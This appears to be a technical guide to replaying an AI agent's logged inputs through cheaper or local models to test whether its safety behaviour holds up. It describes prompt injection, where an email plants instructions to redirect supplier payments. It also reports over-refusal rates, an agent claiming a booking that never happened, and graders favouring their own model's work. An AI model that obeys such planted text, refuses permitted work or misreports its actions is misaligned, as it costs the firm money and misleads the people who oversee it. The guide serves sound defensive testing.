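# Replaying logged agent inputs through cheaper or local models to test whether safety behaviour carries over

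## Replaying logged inputs through another model

A replay test runs inputs that an AI system received in real use through a different model and compares what the two models do. Organisations that run AI agents use these tests when they are considering changing the underlying model, usually to save money.

A wholesaler might have an agent that handles the accounts department's mail, runs on one of the most expensive models on sale, and in six months has leaked nothing, paid nobody it shouldn't have, and passed unusual cases to a person. The firm wants to know whether a much cheaper model, or one on its own machines, would have behaved as safely on the same mail. It can't tell from the expensive model's record. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) reports that thousands of attempts to trick an email agent into leaking a secret failed. He thought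 the large model behind the agent was probably the reason, and wished he had tested weaker ones too. A developer's informal account, ShiftMag's *I Tried to Get OpenClaw to Betray Me*, suggests that such tests matter, because defences that had caught every attack worked only some of the time when the same agent ran on a cheaper model.

Replaying logged inputs through a small model can save a lot of money. Providers charge by the token, which is roughly four characters of English (Anthropic, *Pricing*). In December 2026, a million input tokens cost $8 and a million output tokens $40 on a large model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). A small model from the same company cost $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens (Anthropic, *Claude Haiku 5.5*). The large model therefore cost 80 times as much, or 16 times as much for longer prompts and about 20 times as much for repeated text that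 the provider had cached from an earlier call. List prices are only a rough guide, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, the software developer Willison (2026) counted about 1.25 times as many tokens for one long prompt as on the previous Haiku. Running a model on the firm's own machines costs hardware and electricity instead, and keeps the mail on the premises.

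### One logged run

An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as email, a browser or a command line and reading their results. A tool call is a structured request in the model's output for a piece of software to do something. The model only produces text, so other software, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) describes the harness more broadly as "the full contract around the model", including the instructions and the choice of tools.

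Suppose a supplier writes to the wholesaler asking for a copy of an invoice and, in the last line, asks for future payments to go to a new bank account. The harness builds the model's first input from the firm's standing instructions (including a rule that only a person may change payment details), a description of each tool, and a notice that mail has arrived. The model calls the tool that opens the message, and the harness runs the call and appends the message text to the input. Next the model calls the invoice search, and the harness appends the invoice. In its third response, the model makes two calls, one to send the supplier the invoice and one to pass the bank request to a member of staff.

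That full sequence of inputs, responses, tool calls and results is the trajectory, also called a trace or transcript. A prefix is everything in the model's context when it must produce its next response. This short run contains three prefixes, each including the one before. The run could have gone wrong at the last prefix, where a different model might have called the tool that edits supplier records.

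A trajectory can also mislead about what happened. Anthropic's engineering guidance on testing agents separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. For the wholesaler, the outcome is the bank account in the supplier's record, regardless of what the agent told the supplier.

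Agents use far more input tokens than output tokens because the harness sends the whole prefix each time. If the three prefixes are 6,000, 7,000 and 8,000 tokens and the responses total 600, the run costs about 19 cents on Fable 5.2 and a quarter of a cent on Haiku 5.5, before any caching. At a thousand such messages a day, the firm would pay $192 a day on Fable 5.2 or $2.40 on Haiku 5.5.

### What makes a test a replay

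The original model is the one that handled the traffic when the firm logged it. The candidate model is the one the firm is considering, which may be cheaper, smaller, local or from another provider. In a single-step replay, the tester gives the candidate an unchanged logged prefix and has it produce only the next response. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to forecast how OpenAI's unreleased models will behave.

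Written out, the measurement is simple. Draw n prefixes h₁ … hₙ from the log. For each hᵢ the candidate generates a response aᵢ, and a grader g, which may be a rule, a program, a person or another language model, gives 1 if the response is unsafe in that context and 0 if it is safe. The estimated rate of unsafe responses is

(1/n) × [g(h₁, a₁) + … + g(hₙ, aₙ)].

The tester computes the same figure for the original model and compares the two. Because both models receive identical prefixes, the tester can also compare their responses to individual messages. For example, the original model passed the request about the bank account to a person, whereas the candidate changed the record.

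In a continued replay, the candidate keeps acting after its first response, so it needs tool results, which the tester must take from the recording, simulate, or produce in a restored copy of the environment. A control replay runs the original model again on its own logged inputs to show how much the results vary when the model stays the same. On the figures above, a single-step replay of a thousand runs costs $2.40 on the candidate, or $1.20 at the discount providers give for batches that can wait. The control on the original model costs $192, or $96 in a batch, so it accounts for most of the total.

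Replaying logged inputs is easy to confuse with several related kinds of test, such as running a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually the same for everybody, that its makers wrote or chose to be hard or revealing. It can include attacks the wholesaler has never received, which is an advantage when testing for rare and severe failures. But it gives little indication of how often a model would make mistakes on the wholesaler's own invoices, with its instructions and tools.

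A live split test uses the firm's own traffic, assigning users at random to the old system or the new one and comparing the results. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) calls this the simplest way to find out whether a change is an improvement, but notes that the firm must build the complete change first, each experiment typically takes a couple of months, and the volume of traffic limits how many can run. The paper is about advertising, where a bad variant loses clicks. A bad variant of an email agent sends real mail to suppliers, so giving a model access to the mailbox is a poor way to start testing whether it is safe.

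Shadow deployment removes that danger. A second model receives a copy of the live traffic, and the harness discards its output. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* guidance describes the ordinary software version, in which a new release gets the same traffic as the old one without users noticing. The main difference from replay is that a shadow model receives each message once, as it arrives, whereas a tester can run a stored prefix through ten candidates, or through one candidate fifty times, and can use months-old traffic. A shadow deployment that stores its inputs is in effect building a replay set. Discarding the output creates a problem for agents that web services rarely have, because if nobody runs the shadow model's tool calls, it has no results to continue from.

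Record-and-replay debugging is older than language models. A programmer records every unpredictable input to a program, then reruns the same program on the recording to reproduce a bug exactly. A replay test needs a similar recording, but the tester changes the model to see where the new run differs from the original.

Tahir's (2026) talk, *Your Agents Need a Save Button*, shows how close the two practices have become. Tahir co-founded the company behind the tool in the demonstration, which saves an agent's state at checkpoints so that a developer can restart a run from the middle with one thing changed. In the demonstration, a customer-support agent had decided to send a case to a human. Restarted from a checkpoint with the much smaller GPT-5 nano, it made the same decision at lower cost, a result that on its own would have favoured switching models. Tahir then presented a replay of the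 same substitution across a group of support cases, and an automated analysis of the results recommended against shipping the cheaper model. The talk gives no count of failures, so the example is weak evidence about that model, but it is a fair warning against relying on one replay.

### Origins in software testing and causal inference

Web companies were replaying production traffic long before they had agents. Twitter's *Diffy*, a tool the company described in 2015, sends each request to three running copies of a service, one with the new code and two with the last code known to be good. Differences between the new copy and an old one may be bugs, but the two old copies can differ only through noise, which Diffy measures alongside the raw differences, according to Twitter's documentation. The control replay uses the same method for language models, where it is more necessary because most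 models choose their words partly at random. *Automatic Prevention of Accidents in Production* (Park, 2020) describes sampling production requests at Google and replaying them in a separate environment, which covered many corner cases without hand-written tests. Park's framework also handled requests that change stored data, which are equivalent to an agent's calls to send an email or edit a record.

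Comparing outputs shows where the models differ, but whether those differences predict what would have happened under the new model is a causal question. Bottou and colleagues supplied the theory for it while working on the system that places advertisements on Microsoft's Bing search pages. They ask how a system would have performed during data collection if model M* had been used instead of model M. Williams and colleagues cite them for this framing of a change of model.

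They use a medical example to explain why a firm should not just give the cheap model some of the mail and compare error rates. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients with kidney stones, and a less invasive procedure succeeded in 83% of another 350. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%), because doctors had sent the easier cases to the milder treatment. A firm that routes newsletters and routine receipts to the small model and keeps disputes for the large one will get a misleading comparison for the same reason, and may conclude that the small model is safer. Replay avoids this by giving both models the same cases.

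Bottou and colleagues write that estimating a counterfactual by replay requires knowing all the functional dependencies on every causal path from the point of intervention to the point of measurement. An image classifier easily meets this condition, because the new classifier can be run on the stored images and its labels compared directly with the true ones. The condition fails for the kidney patients because nobody can compute how a patient would have responded to the other treatment.

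Whether a replay is enough to test an email agent depends on what the firm measures. If the firm measures the next response to a logged prefix, the tester only has to run one step. If it measures money lost by the end of the month, the outcome also depends on tool results, the supplier's answer and the attention of whoever reads the escalated cases, and the log records none of these for an action that never took place. A replay therefore answers a question about what would happen if nobody reacted to the new model. Bottou and colleagues accept such questions as legitimate, provided the assumption is explicit.

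They also work around missing reactions by reweighting logged outcomes instead of generating new ones. Each outcome's weight is proportional to P*/P, the probability of the logged action under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. The method needs some randomness in the original system's choices, and it works best when the two models often choose the same action. It suits free text badly because two models may both decline the bank request in almost entirely different words, so the weight on any exact logged reply would be close to zero or enormous. For agents, it is more natural to regenerate the response and grade it.

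### Three changes behind a lower price

"A cheaper model" can mean one with fewer parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Such a model may be less capable even if it has the same developer and general style of training, but size alone is a poor predictor of whether its safety behaviour will also be worse. Anthropic reported that its mid-range Claude Sonnet 5 improved on its predecessor in most measures of alignment (roughly, how far a model behaves as its developer intends) but fell short of the company's more capable recent models. In contrast, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* of October 2025 reported that the small model's safety profile compared favourably with those of the company's other models at the time.

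Switching models can also mean switching to one trained by another developer. Willison notes that Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna have the same list price for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, so the wholesaler could move to either. The two developers made different decisions about when their models should refuse, when they should ask, and whose instructions count. Published safety figures are little help in choosing between the models because developers measure safety differently. For prompt injection (text in an email, web page or file that tries to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions), the news site VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported the share of attempts that succeed, while OpenAI reported a robustness score, where higher is better, on attacks it already knew. Replaying its own log through both models would let the wholesaler compare them using the same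 measure.

The least visible change is in how the same model is served. A firm that downloads a model may quantise it, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Another host may use different settings or leave out a filter. Williams and colleagues found that measured failure rates shifted even in OpenAI's own test setup, which served the same model slightly differently from the live product. Some protection also sits outside the weights. Anthropic, for example, automatically routes many flagged biology and cybersecurity queries from Fable 5.2 to less capable models. According to VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, attackers hijacked it in 31.5% of attempts without the provider's safeguards and in 0.5% with them.

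The harness and the task affect results as much as any of these factors, so a tester has to keep them constant. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts of one attack in a restricted coding environment, but that when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

A firm that replaces a large hosted model with a smaller, compressed open model from another company changes size, compression and training at once, and a replay measures only their combined effect. Testing intermediate models can separate some of these effects. Running the open model on the same prefixes at full precision and then compressed isolates the effect of compression. A small model from the original developer gives a rough estimate of the effect of size, though developers rarely train two sizes identically. No comparable test isolates the effect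 of one company's training from another's, because no two companies sell models that differ only in training.

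## What it means for safety behaviour to transfer

A firm that reports that its agent's safety "transferred" to a cheaper model could mean any of four things, and the same replay can support one of them and contradict another. To express each as a simple formula, let Oᵢ be the grader's mark for the original model's response to logged prefix i (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), and let Cᵢ be the grader's mark for the candidate model's response to the same prefix.

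### Four claims

**The unsafe rate stays within a margin.** If U_O and U_C are the two models' unsafe rates, the claim is

U_C − U_O ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest increase the firm will accept. Statisticians call this non-inferiority. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends it for candidates that are cheaper or simpler than the model in use and only need to be not meaningfully worse, with the margin fixed in advance. The burden of proof falls on the candidate. As *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains, the test assumes that the new model is worse by more than the margin until the data show otherwise.

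Margins from capability testing are usually far too wide for safety. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) allowed compressed coding models a margin of 3 percentage points, or about 16 of 542 tasks. If an agent is unsafe on 0.4% of its mail, a 3-point margin would let through a candidate that is unsafe eight times as often.

**Safe cases stay safe.** Here the tester looks only at the prefixes the original handled safely and calculates the share that the candidate also handles safely:

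K = (number with Oᵢ = 0 and Cᵢ = 0) / (number with Oᵢ = 0).

*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) uses the same ratio for correct answers and calls it backward trust compatibility. Sheng and Lu call 1 − K the negative flip rate in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026). *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines that rate over all inputs instead, which makes little difference when the original rarely fails.

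**The ranking of failure types is kept.** The tester sorts the kinds of failure from most to least common for each model and compares the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation. With k types and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + … + d_k²) / (k(k² − 1)),

where dⱼ is the difference between type j's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. This matters because a firm usually builds its safeguards around the failures it has already seen.

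**The ranking of models stays the same.** The formula is the same, but it now compares the order of models in two settings, such as a replay and live use. A firm choosing among five candidates may need only this order to carry over. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compared the order of OpenAI's models on old public conversations with their order in production, one failure type at a time, and found an average correlation of 0.57. But a correct order does not show the level of risk, since every model could fail ten times as often in live use and the order would be the same.

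### Where the claims come apart

Suppose the wholesaler replays 2,000 logged prefixes, with these (invented) results:

| | Candidate safe | Candidate unsafe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original safe | 1,971 | 21 | 1,992 |
| Original unsafe | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 1,974 | 26 | 2,000 |

The original is unsafe on 0.4% of prefixes and the candidate on 1.3%, more than three times as often. The difference of 0.9 percentage points exceeds a margin of half a point, so the candidate is rejected even before allowing for chance. Yet the candidate stays safe on 1,971 of the 1,992 cases where the original was safe, and a supplier could truthfully cite that 98.9% to promote it.

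The K of 98.9% provides almost no reassurance. The candidate is safe on 98.7% of all prefixes, so K would be about 98.7% even if its failures were unrelated to the original's. When failures are rare, K is close to 100% for almost any model. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* recommends also calculating the share of the new model's errors that the old model made too. Here that share is 5 of 26, so 81% of the candidate's failures are on prefixes that the original handled safely.

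Comparing the unsafe rates can also mislead, because their difference depends only on the net change, here 21 minus 3. If the original alone had failed on 21 prefixes instead of 3, both models would have an unsafe rate of 1.3%. The candidate would then pass any margin, even though it would still fail on 21 messages that the firm's agent used to handle safely.

Offsetting changes like these are common when companies update their models. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), Xu and Wu put 900 benchmark questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher on average than GPT-5.4 on an instruction-following test, but did reliably worse on 8.3% of the items. These tests measured capability, but an average safety score can hide offsetting changes in the same way.

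The table doesn't record what kind of failure occurred. Suppose the original sent documents to the wrong person five times, changed payment details without approval twice, and obeyed an instruction planted in an email once. The candidate's counts for the same three types are 4, 8 and 14. The order is reversed, so the rank correlation ρ is −1. A filter that checks recipients' addresses would catch most of the original's failures but few of the candidate's.

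Real models usually differ less sharply. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models as coding agents on 716 tasks in sandboxed projects. All 13 did worst when a warning in the project's files made an ordinary request unsafe. The models differed on the other two sources of harm. Eight were unsafe more often when someone had planted malicious instructions, and the other five when the agent was free to choose a risky shortcut.

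Rankings of models can stay similar when the harness changes but shift when the kind of danger changes. Hu and colleagues reran 100 of the tasks in three harnesses and found rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 between harnesses. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on several agent-safety benchmarks. The small Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but second to last on resistance to planted instructions.

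### Scoring safety and task success together

Llama's first place may have little to do with caution. AgentHarm scores a model by how much of the harmful task it completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe, just like one that refuses.

A replay has the same weakness. A small model that can't form a valid call to the supplier database will never change a supplier's bank details, and a model that refuses every request will look even safer, with an unsafe rate of zero.

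Such failures are frequent enough to distort results. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), roughly 35–49% of tasks failed before the agent reached a point where it could do harm, typically because of trouble with web navigation, logins or tools. The test setup can also cause these failures. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured an attack success rate of only 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but warns against reading this as robustness because a spending cap had cut the runs short. *AgentAbstain* (2026) points out that if a payment fails only because the account is empty, nobody can attribute the safe result to the model's reasoning.

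The remedy is to record both whether each run was safe and whether the task got done. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for robots, calls the four combinations safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. For the wholesaler, "done" should mean that the agent did what its instructions required, so passing a bank request to a member of staff counts as done. A single-step replay never reaches the end of a task, so the nearest equivalent is whether the response was a valid and useful next step.

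Here are invented results for 1,000 continued replays:

| Outcome | Original | Candidate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe, done | 930 | 380 |
| Unsafe, done | 12 | 10 |
| Safe, not done: incapable | 20 | 580 |
| Safe, not done: needless refusal | 30 | 25 |
| Unsafe, not done | 8 | 5 |

Among runs where the model could do the work, the candidate is unsafe more often than the original, in 15 of 420 runs (3.6%) against 20 of 980 (2.0%). The candidate looks safer over all runs, with 15 unsafe runs (1.5%) against 20 (2.0%), because 580 of its runs ended safely when it couldn't do the work.

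The same thing happens in the results of Hu and colleagues, who leave incapable runs out of their main safety figure. By that measure, Ling-flash-2.0 was worse than GLM-5, with harmful violations in 75.4% of the remaining runs against 71.0%. But Ling-flash-2.0 was incapable in 24.6% of all runs and GLM-5 in 11.9%. With those runs included, the harmful shares work out to 56.9% for Ling-flash-2.0 and 62.6% for GLM-5, so Ling-flash-2.0 looks safer.

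The rate over all runs describes the harm the firm would see if it deployed the candidate as tested. The rate over capable runs gives a rough estimate of what would happen if an engineer then fixed the tool-call format. At 3.6%, a thousand runs would produce about 36 unsafe ones instead of 15. The estimate is rough because the 420 runs the candidate managed were probably the easier ones. Comparing the models only on inputs that both could handle removes part of this bias but ignores the hard cases. *LPS-Bench* (2026) notes that its own safety rate leaves out failed executions and so does not measure reliability.

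Wang and colleagues used a more cautious method for a benchmark on which some models gave valid outputs for as few as 38.7% of the items. They counted every invalid output first as safe and then as a successful attack. Treating the candidate's 580 incapable runs the same way gives an unsafe rate between 1.5% and 59.5%. The upper figure is implausible, but a range that wide suggests that the replay provides little evidence about the candidate's safety.

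Before concluding that a model is incapable, the tester should check whether it failed only because of formatting. A harness built around the original model's output format may reject sensible calls from another model. Xu and Wu found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on instruction-following under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points below when the scoring allowed small formatting differences.

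Completing the task doesn't show that a run was safe either. In *AgentS4D* (2026), 97% of the unsafe runs still completed the task. For example, an agent that sends the supplier the invoice and also changes the bank account has still done what the supplier asked.

### Telling refusal from incapacity

A needless refusal and a failed tool call both leave the work undone, but they need different fixes. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) separate them in *AgentBoundary* by checking whether the agent, when it stopped, still had a safe action that could lead to completion. If it did, and it refused or avoided that action, the run counts as over-refusal. An ordinary failure counts only if the trajectory shows that the model misjudged safety or permission.

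They also test different versions of the same workflow, including one that looks risky but is authorised and one that looks routine but is forbidden. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 both scored 99.5% for safety on the forbidden tasks, but GPT-5.5 completed 28.7% of the risky-looking authorised tasks and Kimi K3 completed 58.7%. The small SmolLM3-3B scored 78.7% for safety on the forbidden tasks but completed only 4.6% of the authorised ones, so its safety score isn't good evidence of caution.

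Refusals and unsafe actions don't always trade off, so a cheaper model can be both more dangerous and more obstructive. In early results from *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an unsafe completion rate of 41% and an over-refusal rate of 30%, against 5% and 9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. *BLINDSPOT* puts runs that a broken tool or environment cut short under a separate "indeterminate" label, so that neither model gets credit or blame for them.

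### Grading the responses

If a response can be graded with a rule, that's usually the best way to grade it. For example, a few lines of code can mark a response unsafe if the wholesaler's agent calls the tool that edits bank details with no approval on record. In a continued replay, code can also inspect the supplier record afterwards. It's harder to write a rule for whether an email reveals too much about a customer, so a person or a language model has to read it.

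Hu and colleagues combine rules with a language model by running the rules first. The model can then add violations but can't cancel one that a rule has found. *OpenAgentSafety* supports giving rules priority, because its language-model grader sometimes passed runs in which a rule had detected a leaked document. But rules also make mistakes. In *INFUSE*, the rules and the language model disagreed on 10.8% of 41,824 runs. Only the language model flagged about three quarters of these, and a manual check found that they were mostly runs in which the agent had begun to follow the attacker but hadn't finished. In the rest, a rule had typically matched something the agent would have done anyway. It seems sensible to have a person read the disagreements.

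The grader shouldn't know which model wrote the response. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), language models raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another's, regardless of who had produced it. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) applies this kind of blinding to agents by showing reviewers the earlier dialogue, the proposed tool call, the relevant records and the policy, but not the model's identity or the action's outcome.

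Hiding a model's name isn't enough to prevent self-preference if the grader can recognise the model's writing style. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that eight language models grading medical answers favoured their own even when the names were hidden, and that revealing the names slightly reduced the bias. In the label experiment, by contrast, the material had no writing style to recognise, and self-preference disappeared under blind grading. It is therefore better to grade the structured tool call separately from the prose around it and, where possible, to use a grader from neither model's family. Repeating the grading with a second grader is a further check.

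Any automatic grader also needs to be checked against human labels on data like the firm's own, because graders err in different directions. In *SARSteer* (2025), people labelled 500 responses from audio models. The language-model grader wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 they judged safe but missed only 3 of the 186 they judged unsafe. The false alarms were refusals that went on to discuss the topic harmlessly, so these errors would have lowered the score of a cautious, talkative model the most. The single grader in *INFUSE* erred the other way, missing 24 of the 60 runs in which people judged that the agent had complied with the attack. The sample deliberately included many disputed runs, so that error rate is probably higher than usual. A majority vote of three graders from different companies matched the human labels much better.

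When unsafe responses are rare, false alarms do most of the damage, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) shows. If the true unsafe rate is θ, the grader catches a share r of unsafe responses, and it wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, the measured rate is

m = rθ + f(1 − θ).

In the 2,000-prefix table, a fairly good grader with r = 90% and f = 1% would turn the original's 0.4% into 1.4% and the candidate's 1.3% into 2.2%, shrinking a threefold difference to about 1.6 times. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from human labels and correcting the result, here using θ = (m − f)/(r − f), where m is the measured rate. If the grader's error rates vary with the models' styles, each model needs its own estimates. At this scale, a person could simply read every flagged response, since there would be only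 about 70 from the two models.

A single summary score can hide that a grader doesn't distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones at all. Wang and colleagues calculated that on R-Judge, a benchmark of stored agent runs, answering "unsafe" every time earns an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested. Reporting misses and false alarms separately avoids this problem.

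### Severity and whose rules apply

If every unsafe response counts as 1, a misdirected receipt counts as much as a diverted payment. The tester can instead weight failures by severity. If sending a document to the wrong person counts as 1 and each of the other two failure types counts as 10, the original's eight failures total 35 and the candidate's 26 total 224. The candidate is then more than six times as bad as the original, rather than about three times. The weights are a business judgement, so the firm should set them before seeing the results and publish the unweighted counts beside the weighted totals. For longer runs, *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) measures severity as the share of a task's harmful steps that the agent carried out, which distinguishes an agent that stops after one step from one that completes the task.

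Whether safety behaviour transfers depends on what counts as "safe", and developers don't agree on that. Because companies permit different content, Sheahan and Carroll asked an OpenAI model to flag anything it judged misaligned, rather than applying OpenAI's internal categories to other companies' models. This avoids imposing a written policy, but the standard then depends on the grader.

The wholesaler has an easier task because it can write its own standard. Its instructions already allow only a person to change payment details, and it can hold both models to that rule whatever their developers think. The grader has to apply the rules and permissions in force at the point in the run being tested, as Asif and colleagues do, since the same action may be allowed before an approval expires and forbidden afterwards. Using the original model's behaviour as the standard would be simpler still,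 but it would penalise the candidate on the three prefixes where the candidate was safe and the original wasn't.

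## Recording agent runs and giving another model the same input

To test a cheaper model on the wholesaler's mail, an engineer needs an exact copy of every prefix the original model received. Each prefix contains much more than the email, and may include notes the agent saved last week. If any part differs, the two models are responding to different inputs.

### What to log

The harness should save a record every time it calls the model, with at least these items:

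| Item | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Assembled context | All messages in order, after the harness has added, cut or summarised anything |
| Serialised request | The exact data that the harness sent to the provider |
| System prompt | The firm's standing instructions, with a version number |
| Tool definitions | Each tool's name, description and argument format |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how random the choice of words is), output limit, reasoning effort |
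| Memory and files | Saved notes, and the files and records the agent could open |
| Tool calls and results | Full arguments, returned values, errors and retries |
| Time | When the call happened, and any date the model saw |
| Model name | The name the harness requested and the name the provider reported |
| Raw response | The model's output before any other software interpreted it |

Saving both the context and the serialised request is useful because settings can get lost between the two. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on two synthetic finance tasks. The logs listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the requests omitted the setting, so the models ran at the provider's default. Anyone replaying those runs from the logged settings would have unknowingly changed the temperature.

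The same experiments show why a harness should keep the raw response. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in the last option on the task's list, which was "investigate" for one task and "quarantine" for the other. The records don't distinguish these defaults from decisions the model made. In a safety test, this would make a weak model look safer than it is, because both defaults are cautious. A model that produced gibberish would appear to be sending every hard case for review. A harness should also only add to its log, never rewrite it. This software rewrote the logs of some cases and replaced their tool results with empty lists, which made it impossible to check later whether the evidence supported the answers.

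A tester can compare only what the log records. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, Claude Sonnet 4 examined a record with a negative trade price three times and answered "quarantine" each time, but it called the tool that alerts a person only on the first run. Across 50 cases of that kind, it made the same decision on all three runs in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in 26%. A log of final answers would not show most of that variation. For the wholesaler, tool names aren't enough either, because a call to the email tool looks the same whether the invoice goes to the supplier or to a stranger.

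A single-step replay needs only what was in the context, because the tester never runs the candidate's tool calls. A continued replay also needs the mailbox, the supplier database and the agent's files as they were at that moment. Copying the files back may not be enough. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which restored environments had lost the position of a random-number generator, so software that depended on it could behave differently after the restart.

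If the agent searched the firm's documents, the log should contain the passages that reached the model, because the same search today may return different ones. The original date also matters, because an invoice due within a week when the run was recorded in March would be long overdue in a December replay, and an approval may have expired. If the harness inserts the current date whenever it builds a request, a replay from stored parts will give the candidate the wrong date.

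The model's name needs two fields because a provider can change the model it serves under a name. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment. The wholesaler should therefore run the control replay over the same days as the candidate's, rather than compare the candidate's new responses only with the original's responses from the spring.

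### Recording inside the harness

A recording is most complete when it is made inside the harness's own code, just before a request is sent. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes TRACE, which runs experiments on agents and records them this way. TRACE uses Pi, an open-source harness that lets programmers attach code at several points, including just after Pi has assembled the request in the provider's format. TRACE's logging code runs at that point, unseen by the agent. It saves the system prompt, the complete context, the serialised request, every tool definition and call, every file change, how each saved memory was selected and inserted, and both model names.

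Pi normally loads any project instructions and extensions it finds on the machine, but TRACE turns this off so that a researcher's own setup can't affect an experiment. TRACE also starts each run in a new temporary workspace. The tester can replace a tool with a fixture, which returns a preset result, and can run the trials in random order so that a change in a provider's model partway through doesn't affect only one side of the comparison.

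Hagar's main experiment illustrates how much a single line of context can matter. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, 3,000 times in all, with the same ten search results for each question. Conditions differed by at most one short saved memory about the user. When the memory named a publisher the user liked, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. A memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

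The models also reacted differently to the same memory. With no memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 24% of its answers. When the memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity, the figure was 54%. The three OpenAI models never cited such an article, with or without the memory. Citing an article doesn't necessarily mean endorsing it. Still, a replay that left out the memory would have understated the difference between Opus 5.5 and the OpenAI models by more than half. The same problem would arise if the wholesaler's agent had saved a note that a certain supplier is trustworthy and the replay left it out.

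TRACE is a research tool, and Hagar doesn't try to reproduce any commercial product with it. A firm that runs its agent in another harness would have to add equivalent logging there, which it can't do if the harness belongs to a vendor who gives no access to the code.

### Recording network traffic

When nobody can change the agent, a network proxy can record its runs instead. The proxy sits between the agent and the outside services, decrypts each message, saves a copy and passes it on. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, an open-source tool of this type. According to its documentation, agrepl works with agents in any programming language and requires no changes to their code.

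A proxy captures prefixes well because most harnesses send the whole conversation with every request. It works less well if the harness has the provider store the conversation and sends only the newest message. It also can't directly record what tools do on the agent's own machine. If the agent reads a local file, the proxy records the contents only when the harness sends them to the model in the next request, and it may never record the effect of the last tool call in a run.

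During a replay, agrepl blocks all outside network access and answers each new request with its recorded response, which it finds using a request-key matching function, K(s). Mudasiru tested it on 250 replays across five workloads and reports perfect fidelity, with the median step taking 98.3% less time. The speedup came from not running a model. According to the documentation, "Replay is a lookup, not a re-execution." This is useful for reproducing a bug but provides no evidence about how a different model would behave. To test a candidate, the wholesaler could use agrepl's recordings but would need its own code to send the prefixes to the new model.

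Other products use "replay" just as loosely. NovaFabric has five replay modes, and three of them only read the old record. One of those three scores the recorded responses by similarity of text, not meaning. In NovaFabric's experimental "intervention" mode, a tester can substitute a model's responses and rerun the agent's program with them.

The design of the matching key matters a lot when the model changes. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that computes a hash, a short fingerprint of some data, from the system message, the user messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. If the tester changes the model's name, the fingerprint changes too, so the system can't return one of the original model's stored answers. Tool results have a separate key, made from the tool's name and its arguments. If the candidate searches for the same invoice with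 the same arguments, it can therefore get the recorded result. (If it searches for something else, the tester has to decide what it gets.)

If the cache key left out the model's name, the cache would return the original model's responses and the test would attribute them to the candidate, which would then appear exactly as safe as the original. Responses that match the original's at every prefix are therefore a reason to check the cache.

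### Recording at the tools

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, record agent runs in a third place. Their Agent Execution Record, designed at Oracle for agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, has the agent write down what it intended, observed and concluded at each step. They accept that an agent may invent a justification afterwards, so they don't rely on its account of what it did.

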